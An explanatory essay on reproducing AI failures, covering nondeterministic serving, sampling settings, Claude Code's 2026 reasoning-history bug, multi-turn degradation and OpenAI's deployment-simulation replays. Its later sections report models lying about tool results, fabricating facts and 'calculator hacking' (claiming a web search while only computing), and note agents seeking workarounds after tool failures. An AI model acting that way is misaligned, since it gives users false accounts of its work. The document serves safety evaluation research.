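At the end of August 2025, a prompt sent to "Claude Sonnet 4" reached one of several systems that behaved differently, and users could not tell from the name which one had answered. Investigators face this problem even when no server is faulty.

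Providers sometimes offer a general name that always points to their newest model. Suppose a chatbot using such a name fails in August, the provider switches the name to a new model in September, and an engineer tests a shortened prompt under that name in October and doesn't see the failure. Both the prompt and the weights have changed, so she cannot tell which made the difference. If both models were available, she could test each with the full and the short prompt, as in the two-line example from Grok's case. If the provider has retired the old model, she can learn whether shortening the prompt matters for the new model, but not whether it matters for the one that failed.

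The same weights can also give different outputs on different serving software or hardware. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) ran models with the same random seed and with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. The outputs still changed significantly with the number of GPUs, the type of GPU or the batch size. The effect is worst in reasoning models, because small numerical errors build up over their very long chains of thought. Notes on these experiments in *FP32 Reasoning* (jianyuh, 2025) report that answer lengths differed by up to 9,000 tokens when the models ran in 16-bit precision (bf16). With 32-bit numbers, the answers diverged less often and much later. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A shift that large could easily prevent an investigator from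 reproducing a failure.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a way to check a model served on its Trainium chips. Engineers first compare the model's benchmark scores with thresholds they have set. They then compare its token scores on individual prompts with reference scores, using *teacher forcing*, which means that at every step they feed the model the reference answer so far instead of its own output. Without this, the two answers would diverge after one early difference, and later scores could not be meaningfully compared. Comparing token scores can reveal a discrepancy that hasn't yet changed any words, but it requires access to those scores, which the users who complained about Claude did not have.

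### Temperature and top-p

Even on identical hardware, the sampling settings can hide a failure or make it look inevitable. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how. The model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, while raising it narrows the gaps. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service agent can next look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Denial has the lowest score, and its probability rises from 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 to 1.9% at 1 and 7.9% at 2, with the same model and customer message.

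For a case with only two possible tokens, the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model continues correctly with probability 95%, and with probability 5% picks a token that starts a failure. Dividing the scores by *T* has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling, so at a temperature of 0.5 the failing token has a probability of

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.0025 / 0.905 = 0.28%.

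At temperature 2, the failing token's probability rises to 18.7%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software simply takes the most probable token, and the failing token never appears. An engineer who sets the temperature to 0 to make her tests repeatable would wrongly conclude that this failure does not exist. If the failing token had a probability of 60%, the same setting would produce the failure every time, and she would overestimate how often customers saw it.

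Top-p can also remove the failure. With a threshold of 0.95, the correct token reaches the threshold alone, so the software discards the failing one. At 0.99, both tokens stay and the failure rate is 5%. The effect of top-p also depends on temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct token has 99.7% of the probability, so even a threshold of 0.99 excludes the failing token. An investigator who copies the temperature from the incident but leaves top-p at a different default may be testing a system that cannot fail in the original way.

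The length of the answer matters for the same reason. If a long answer contains 50 points that each carry a 1% chance of the model going wrong, about 39% of such answers go wrong at least once. A shortened test whose answer has only five of those points fails about 5% of the time, even though the mechanism is the same.

Some providers let developers set a *seed*, the starting value for the program that generates the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same input, the same seed and identical arithmetic will produce the same text, token by token. Identical arithmetic is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A seed doesn't fix the probabilities, and providers that offer seeds may promise only a best effort to reproduce outputs because their servers change.

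### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

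Rounding errors in a user's request vary mainly because the server's load varies. The server processes requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch affects how it groups and adds the numbers for each one. Engineers used to attribute the variation to the GPU, which does thousands of calculations in parallel and might finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued in September 2025 that this was not the full explanation, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. Willison quotes the company's observation that batch size also causes variation on servers built on CPUs or TPUs.

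The rounding errors are tiny and usually change nothing, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ. Chugh summarizes the company's test of this on Qwen3-235B, in which a thousand runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All thousand runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so the runs must have kept diverging after that point.

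Using a different name for a place is harmless, but an arithmetic answer can come out wrong. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0, varying only the server load across three levels.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
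| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Accuracy barely changed because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. The system would therefore look stable by its benchmark score, even though an investigator testing one problem might see it fail on a busy afternoon and succeed at night.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities across runs of four models on Nvidia and Huawei chips. They placed each test question in a batch with randomly chosen others, and compared runs only up to the point where the texts diverged, so that the preceding words were always the same. In all four models, the probabilities varied noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were near 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues suggest that recording the token probabilities from one run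 might therefore be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is. An investigator could use those probabilities to find the places worth examining, where the model nearly chose something else.

Removing other users' requests from the server does not completely solve the problem. *Same Request, Different Answer* sent requests one at a time, and outputs could still differ because of *prefix caching*. A server that has recently processed the beginning of a conversation keeps the intermediate results and computes only the new part, which changes how many tokens it handles in one pass. Xin and colleagues describe a related effect in which a model groups its additions differently when it reads 100 tokens and then writes 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. A full replay that feeds the model a recorded conversation, including its own earlier replies, can therefore introduce small numerical differences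 even if the text is identical.

### The cost of a deterministic server

Engineers can remove this variation by rewriting the *kernels*, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that they produced identical outputs across 1,000 runs, though on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and with a slowdown of about 61.5%. Within weeks of the kernels' release, LMSYS had reduced the slowdown to 34.35% in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

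A provider with millions of customers would still hesitate to accept that slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring determinism could force its entire batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%, and suggested this may be why engineers mostly reserve deterministic serving for debugging and verification. Its method lets the server generate text at full speed, then recomputes the chosen requests in a fixed order and discards any tokens that do not match. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size, and processed 15% to 324% more text than servers with batch-invariant kernels.

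Xin and colleagues may have developed the fastest method so far. They noticed that many fast kernels already process each request independently of the others in its batch, and that the variation arises because the server chooses kernels based on the batch. They fixed the few values that determine this choice. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, while the built-in deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

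A provider could feasibly make ordinary customer traffic repeatable, which would help with future incidents. It would not help with past ones, because nobody can now recover which requests shared a batch with a conversation from August 2025. The guarantee also holds only for one model on one hardware setup with one fixed configuration. Even then, a repeatable server can produce the same error every time. If Anthropic's approximate top-k had always run at the same batch size, some prompts might have failed on every attempt. That would have made the bug much easier for engineers to diagnose, but worse for the users who sent those prompts.

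### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an investigator needs enough runs to bring that number down to 5%:

| Failure rate | Where it comes from | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full replay of the invented airline incident | 9 |
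| 5% | Two-token example at temperature 1 | 59 |
| 0.8% | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests in early August | 373 |
| 0.28% | Two-token example at temperature 0.5 | 1,083 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a prompt fails 0.8% of the time, an engineer who tries it 50 times has a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

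The estimate of 373 runs is too low for the Claude incident, because 0.8% is the share of requests that went to a wrong server, and not all of them can have produced a visibly bad answer. If one in five did, the failure rate would be 0.16% and the engineer would need 1,871 runs. Healthy servers also produce some bad answers, so seeing one would prove little. The engineer would need even more runs to show that bad answers were more common than usual.

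The same arithmetic limits what she can claim after a repair. If the failure rate was 0.8% and she sees no failures in 373 runs of the repaired system, she would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none without the repair.

Sticky routing breaks the assumption that the runs are independent. Suppose the router assigns a server when a session begins and never changes it. An engineer who sends all 373 requests in one session tests only one server. That server has a 99.2% chance of being healthy, so her chance of missing the fault is 99.2%, not 5%. Splitting 400 requests over 20 sessions helps only a little, because the chance that all 20 sessions land on healthy servers is 85%.

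If a user's session lands on a wrong server, her follow-up messages keep going there, and a failing prompt may well fail again when she repeats it. She could reasonably report that Claude fails most of the time, while the engineer who tries the same prompt reports that it never does. In Anthropic's actual routing, follow-up messages were only likely to return to the same server, but this skews reports in the same direction. To bring the chance of missing the fault back to 5%, the engineer would have to open 373 separate sessions, and the router would have to assign each one independently. An outsider can't check whether it does.

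## Claude Code's forgetfulness in March and April 2026: conversation history

In spring 2026, programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. The faults were in the software between the programmer and the model, which decides what text the model receives and how long it reasons, whereas Anthropic's 2025 bugs had been in the servers that ran the model. One of the 2026 faults deleted part of the conversation history.

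### Three changes that looked like one decline

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, medium instead of high | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Loss of earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
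| An instruction limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. A message in the program told users about the change, but most stayed on the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. An investigator who reran one of these users' prompts at high effort would therefore have been testing a different configuration.

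The changes affected different users at different times. Users who worked in short sittings would have noticed a decline in early March but nothing new on March 26. Those who had manually set the effort to high might have noticed nothing until late March, when they returned to a session after a long break. The length instruction arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so its effects looked like faults in the new model. Programmers who switched back to Opus 4.6 to check would have received the same instruction.

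Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Some heavy users canceled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

### What the model saw at turn six

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it made an edit. After an hour of inactivity, the cached results for the conversation have expired, and the server must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a session of 900,000 tokens and uses a large part of her usage allowance on one message.

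Anthropic planned to shorten such conversations by clearing the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then to resume sending the full reasoning history. But a bug left the clearing turned on, so every request for the rest of the session made the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

In an invented session, a programmer asks Claude Code to correct the times on an order page, which are an hour off. Claude reasons that the stored times are right and that a billing report depends on them, so it changes only the code that displays them. In its visible reply, Claude says only that it has fixed the page. After turn 3, the programmer leaves for ninety minutes. At turn 6, she asks Claude to fix the same error in the confirmation emails.

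| Input at turn 6 | Healthy session, no long break | Affected session | Investigator's fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages and replies | All | All | None, or a summary |
| Files read and edits made | All | All | None until Claude reads the files again |
| Reasoning from turns 1 to 4 | All | None | None |
| Reasoning from turn 5 | All | Only the most recent block | None |

In the healthy session, Claude can see why it left the stored times alone, and it changes the email code. In the affected session, it can see what it did but not why. It could work out the reason again from the files, but nothing prompts it to, so it may "correct" the stored times and break the billing report. In the fresh session, Claude has to study the code from the beginning. It may find the billing report and make the right change, or it may miss the report and change the stored times. That mistake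 would be the same as in the affected session, but it would have a different cause.

If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software counted that as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning from the task in progress. Anthropic said Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its course, and linked this to the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users had reported.

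### How the bug resembled a weak memory

Long sessions are more likely than short ones to include an hour's break, so failures would have become more common as sessions grew longer, even if length itself did no harm. An engineer who heard only that Claude forgot things in long sessions could reasonably have blamed the model, because language models do get worse over long conversations, and the data might have supported that explanation.

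Pasting the visible conversation into a new session would have made the misreading worse. The pasted text contains the messages and replies but not the reasoning, so Claude might have seemed forgetful there too. The engineer would then have appeared to reproduce the fault in a session without the bug, and might have asked for a model with a better memory.

Removing reasoning from the middle of a conversation changes the text that the cache has to match, so each affected request missed the cache and took more computation to process. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly. The cache misses were a clue that the fault was outside the model, since a forgetful model has no obvious reason to miss the cache. However, Anthropic received the complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits as different problems.

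According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the API applies this kind of clearing on the server, after the user's software has sent the conversation. A user's own records therefore would not have shown how much of the conversation reached the model.

### Why nobody at Anthropic could reproduce it

A test that runs without an hour's pause cannot trigger this bug. The faulty change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's daily use of the tool. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". They may be rare in its tests, but one customer, Willison (2026), had eleven open when he wrote about the incident and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions.

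Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic does not explain how either experiment hid the bug. The engineer in the airline example could not reproduce the incident because her test lacked something that customers had, whereas the Anthropic staff's sessions contained something extra, which is harder to notice because people don't think to remove it.

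Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer, which found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the exact version of Claude Code that customers use.

### Diagnosing the decline from session logs

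Outsiders had only their own logs to work from, and the most detailed analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ credits it to Stella Laurenzo. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from the data, gives the same counts. Claude went from reading 6.6 files for every file it edited before February 13 to reading 2.0 after March 8. The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because complaints began the day more than half of the reasoning blocks were hidden.

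Cherny replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that this change affected only the display. Local transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone analyzing them could mistake hidden reasoning for absent reasoning. The analysis had partly allowed for this by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. By that estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by 67% in late February, before the change, so the change cannot have been the original cause.

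InfoQ concluded that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. Claude's reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. Something else must explain that part of the decline, if it was real. One candidate is the launch of Opus 4.6 on February 9, which introduced *adaptive thinking*, a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. The March data are also harder to interpret because the user went from running one to three simultaneous sessions to running more than ten at times.

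When a user sent in five bad conversations, Cherny checked the company's records and confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not to blame for them. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did so and reported that the results were still poor. Anthropic's April 23 account doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. The history bug was still active at the time, but Cherny does not mention whether any of the five sessions had been idle.

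### A small loss from one instruction

Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed parts of the prompt to measure their effect, as xAI had done with Grok's, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

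As with the 2025 bugs, chance variation between runs can hide a loss of this size. Running many evaluations can also produce a drop in one of them by chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number or size of its evaluations, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models' scores fell on the same test.

Anthropic also says that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so adding it to an older prompt might not have reproduced the problem. The original instruction allowed longer final replies when "the task requires more detail". InfoQ's quotation leaves out that exception, so anyone who rebuilt the prompt from its report would have tested a stricter rule.

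As support for Anthropic's diagnosis, InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found length instructions still in the prompt after the withdrawal and improved Claude's output with a script that counteracted them. This evidence is weak because the script targeted five failings at once.

### The same information in one message or several

The history bug removed useful text, but experiments on conversation history have more often found that earlier turns do harm, even when the user said nothing false in them.

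In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 single-message tasks into pieces, which a simulated user gave to models over several turns. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. The simulated user first asks how long Jay needs, then supplies the facts over later turns. If the melting comes last, a model may already have answered three hours, and would have to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

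They tested 15 models, running each task ten times in each condition. Splitting the information over several turns lowered performance by an average of 39%. To check whether the rewording had caused the drop, they also put all the pieces into one message as a list. Models then kept 95.1% of their original performance. One of the largest losses was on tasks that required calls to other software, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 out of 100 with the original message, 98.1 with the list and 36.3 over several turns.

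Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 with a single message, but over several turns a gap of about 30 points remained. An investigator who replays a long conversation once, even at temperature 0, may therefore get one of the good runs.

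Further tests on four of the six types of task come closest to an investigator's choices:

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, the final message contains everything the model needs, but GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower when the earlier conversation came first. That drop is the effect of the history, and it may be an underestimate. The 2026 version of Laban and colleagues' paper explains that they credited the best answer in each conversation, so a model that answered on several turns had several chances to be right.

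They attribute the failures mainly to models that answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends. Training can remove much of the problem in small models, which supports the view that they are capable enough. Small models trained with the method from *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance over several turns.

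Newer models still show the effect. Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The effect also persists in systems that search documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) distinguishes two mechanisms in these systems: splitting a question changes which documents the search finds, and the conversation itself misleads the model. An investigator who saw only the wrong answer could not tell which mechanism had caused it.

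### Editing only the model's side

Spreading a task over several turns changes when the model receives the user's information and also adds the model's own earlier replies to the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They recorded conversations on similar split tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replayed the same user messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

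On tasks with a right or wrong answer, replacing the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The first figure exaggerates the effect, since some failures would have become successes on any second attempt. The net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6%. For 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues added a better control by also regenerating the final answer with the history unchanged. Replacing the earlier replies raised the average score by 35.8 points more than regeneration alone, so the effect was not just the luck of a second attempt. It would probably be smaller elsewhere, because they had selected conversations in which the model had done badly.

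Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that call other software but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming. A likely reason for the drop is that a programmer's later requests build on code the model has already written. The programming result agrees with what happened in Claude Code, although Anthropic's bug removed the model's reasoning and left its visible replies in place.

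Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, changing at least one reply improved the result. Some of these improvements may have been due to chance, because the researchers tested about six replies per conversation. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A reply's distance from the final message was almost unrelated to its influence, so an investigator who keeps only the last few turns to save space could easily cut the reply that mattered.

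### What a summary leaves out

An investigator who condenses a long conversation into one prompt is likely to list everything the user wanted, in a sensible order. Laban and colleagues tested a similar list, and models did almost as well on it as on the original task. According to The Decoder, the researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to have the model summarize their requests and to start a new chat from the summary. This helps because the summary leaves out the model's earlier mistakes, which also makes it a poor way to reproduce a failure that those mistakes caused.

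A summary may also add information, because the investigator writes it after the failure, when she knows what went wrong. In the invented session, she would probably mention that the billing report depends on the stored times. Claude had lost that fact, so with the summary it would leave the stored times alone and the test would pass. Even a perfect summary of the text would not record that the programmer had been away for ninety minutes.

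Editing the original conversation preserves more, but it can still lose Claude's reasoning, which the API returns in encrypted blocks. According to an Anthropic support page, the API rejects requests from certain accounts and models if anyone has changed the system prompt, the tools or the messages before one of these blocks. The investigator can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, but then the model no longer sees that reasoning.

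Suppose someone changes an early message to find out whether it caused a failure, and the failure goes away. The edit may have fixed it, or the missing reasoning blocks may have changed Claude's behavior. To find out which, they can remove the same blocks from an unedited copy of the conversation, run both versions many times and compare their failure rates.

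## OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT and Codex conversations: tools and their outputs

An investigator with the full text of a conversation may still be unable to reproduce a failure if the software around the model has changed or its tools return different outputs the second time. OpenAI measured the size of this problem in 2026 by replaying real conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent.

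### Forecasts from old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, not to explain particular incidents. In a method they call *deployment simulation*, they took a random sample of conversations with the model then in use, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that showed a given misbehavior was their forecast, which they later compared with the share in the new model's real traffic.

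The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, the researchers replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. These are four of the results from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
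|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replays predicted the size of this increase almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across several releases. If the true rate were 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

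Overall, the replays' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were only about as accurate as assuming it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, because many of the rates barely changed. But the replays gave better forecasts for eight of the eleven kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Williams and colleagues improved their software after GPT-5.4's release, so they did not make the final forecasts entirely in advance, though nobody on the team looked at the real results until those forecasts were set.

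### Separating two kinds of error

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment a second time. This replay is the most useful part of the study for investigating incidents, because the model and the conversations are the same as in real use. If the failure rate differs by more than chance, the difference must come from how the researchers ran the replay.

A same-model replay is close to a full replay, but the researchers used different software from ChatGPT's to generate the replies and removed personal details from the conversations. Removing those details may have changed the results. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that this step was producing false cases of fabricated facts. It did not explain how, but a model might, for example, invent a name to replace one that had been removed.

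Write *r*(5.4) for GPT-5.4's failure rate in real use, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate when it answers its own conversations again, and *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for its rate when it answers GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares a replay with real use of the same model on the same conversations, so it measures the effect of the environment, meaning the sampling software, the tools and everything else around the model. Williams and colleagues call this *environment fidelity error*. The second ratio compares two replays that the researchers ran in the same way, so it measures the effect of changing the mix of conversations. People may ask a new model different things, and the older conversations also contain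 GPT-5.2's replies. Earlier replies can change what a model writes next, as Li and colleagues found when they replaced them with "Acknowledged".

The two errors can cancel each other. In an invented example, a failure occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in real use, but the same-model replay finds only 10, so the environment ratio is 0.5. The older conversations happen to contain twice as many requests that trigger the failure, so the forecast from them is 20 and the second ratio is 2. The product is 1, so the forecast looks perfect. An investigator replaying a real incident already has the right conversation, so only the environment ratio affects her, and her replay would miss half the failures. The exact match for violent wrongdoing in the table therefore does not prove that the replay was faithful.

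Chance also produces errors. If a behavior turns up an average of about 10 times per sample, the counts in two samples will differ by a factor of 1.5 or more in over a third of comparisons, even if nothing has changed. With an average of 250 occurrences per sample, a difference that large would almost never happen.

For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate in real traffic varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI was also updating the system prompt and making other adjustments during those periods. Even so, an investigator should compare a replay with real traffic from the days around the incident, since an average over several months could make a faithful replay look wrong.

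### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The arithmetic may be correct, but the user gets a false account of where the answer came from. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1.

Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They had forecast that it would become much rarer than it had been with GPT-5.2, but it became 3.2 times as common, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. Chance cannot explain the error, because in a sample of about 200,000 conversations the predicted rate would produce three or four cases and the observed rate about 70.

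The researchers attribute the error to the replay environment, and their breakdown of the error supports this. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any of the 20 kinds of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold. The change in conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error, and the environment must explain a factor of at least 8. When GPT-5.4 answered its own conversations again, it can have produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000. The replay missed almost nine out of ten cases even though OpenAI had the exact model and the original conversations.

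The decomposition does not identify which part of the environment was responsible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the sampling software, which they have since corrected, caused their fidelity errors in general, but they do not describe an experiment that restored one part at a time. The browser is another plausible cause. A model can misuse a tool in this way only if the replay includes that tool, and a tool that responds differently from the one in ChatGPT may make the misuse less likely.

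The replays missed calculator hacking in some cases but not all. When the researchers went back to GPT-5.1, they found that their automated search for new problems would have detected the behavior before release. The replays of GPT-5.4 also handled at least one tool-related behavior well, since the forecast for lying about tools was close. Testing a replay system on one failure therefore doesn't show whether it can be trusted for all the others.

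For later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast behavior by comparing the model's replays with replays of the previous model, in this case GPT-5.5, instead of with real traffic. If the replay environment halves both models' failure rates, the ratio between them stays correct. The comparison does not help when the environment suppresses a behavior almost completely, because both rates are then close to zero. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol replays, but this is good evidence that the behavior is gone only if the corrected software can still bring it out in a model known to have it. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations again would test that.

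### Standing in for live tools

Chat replies often need no tools, or only a web search. A programming agent such as Codex may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. Each result depends on the state of those files and services at that moment, which earlier calls may have changed. Unless someone recorded that state, an investigator may have no practical way to rebuild it.

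Connecting the model to live systems is a poor substitute. The files will have changed, and a model that deleted the wrong data in the original incident might do so again. With an unreleased model, the test could cause the harm the researchers were trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the model under test issues a command, the simulator writes a response like the one the real tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and provided the simulator with four aids:

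- The original transcript. If the model makes the same call as before, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure of a service. If the call is only similar, the simulator has to work out a plausible result.
- The code as it stood at the time of the task, including files that the employee had not yet saved to the project's version history. The simulator can run many commands on this copy and return the actual results.
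- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which gives the simulator examples of what each tool typically returns.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

The original transcript is the most direct aid to reproducing an incident, but it becomes less useful as soon as the model departs from it. In the airline example, the recorded search returned an outdated policy page. If the model searches for "refund illness" in the replay instead of "refund policy", the transcript has no result for that search. The simulator may generate a page with the current policy, because that is what an airline's policy page usually describes. The false promise would then disappear because the simulated page was not outdated.

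Temporary failures are particularly easy to lose when tools are simulated. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, for instance by looking for a workaround when they cannot reach a service. A simulator that returned a successful result would remove the obstacle, so the replay would not reproduce the misbehavior.

Even when a simulator returns an error, it may be the wrong kind. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, an office application, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Both versions started each interaction from the same reconstructed state, so any difference came from how the tools worked. The baseline simulator returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes and formats. A more careful simulator, built in code, scored roughly three times as high as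 the baseline on two measures of text similarity to the real responses. An agent may ask for access if an error code identifies a missing permission, but may just try again if the message is only "request failed".

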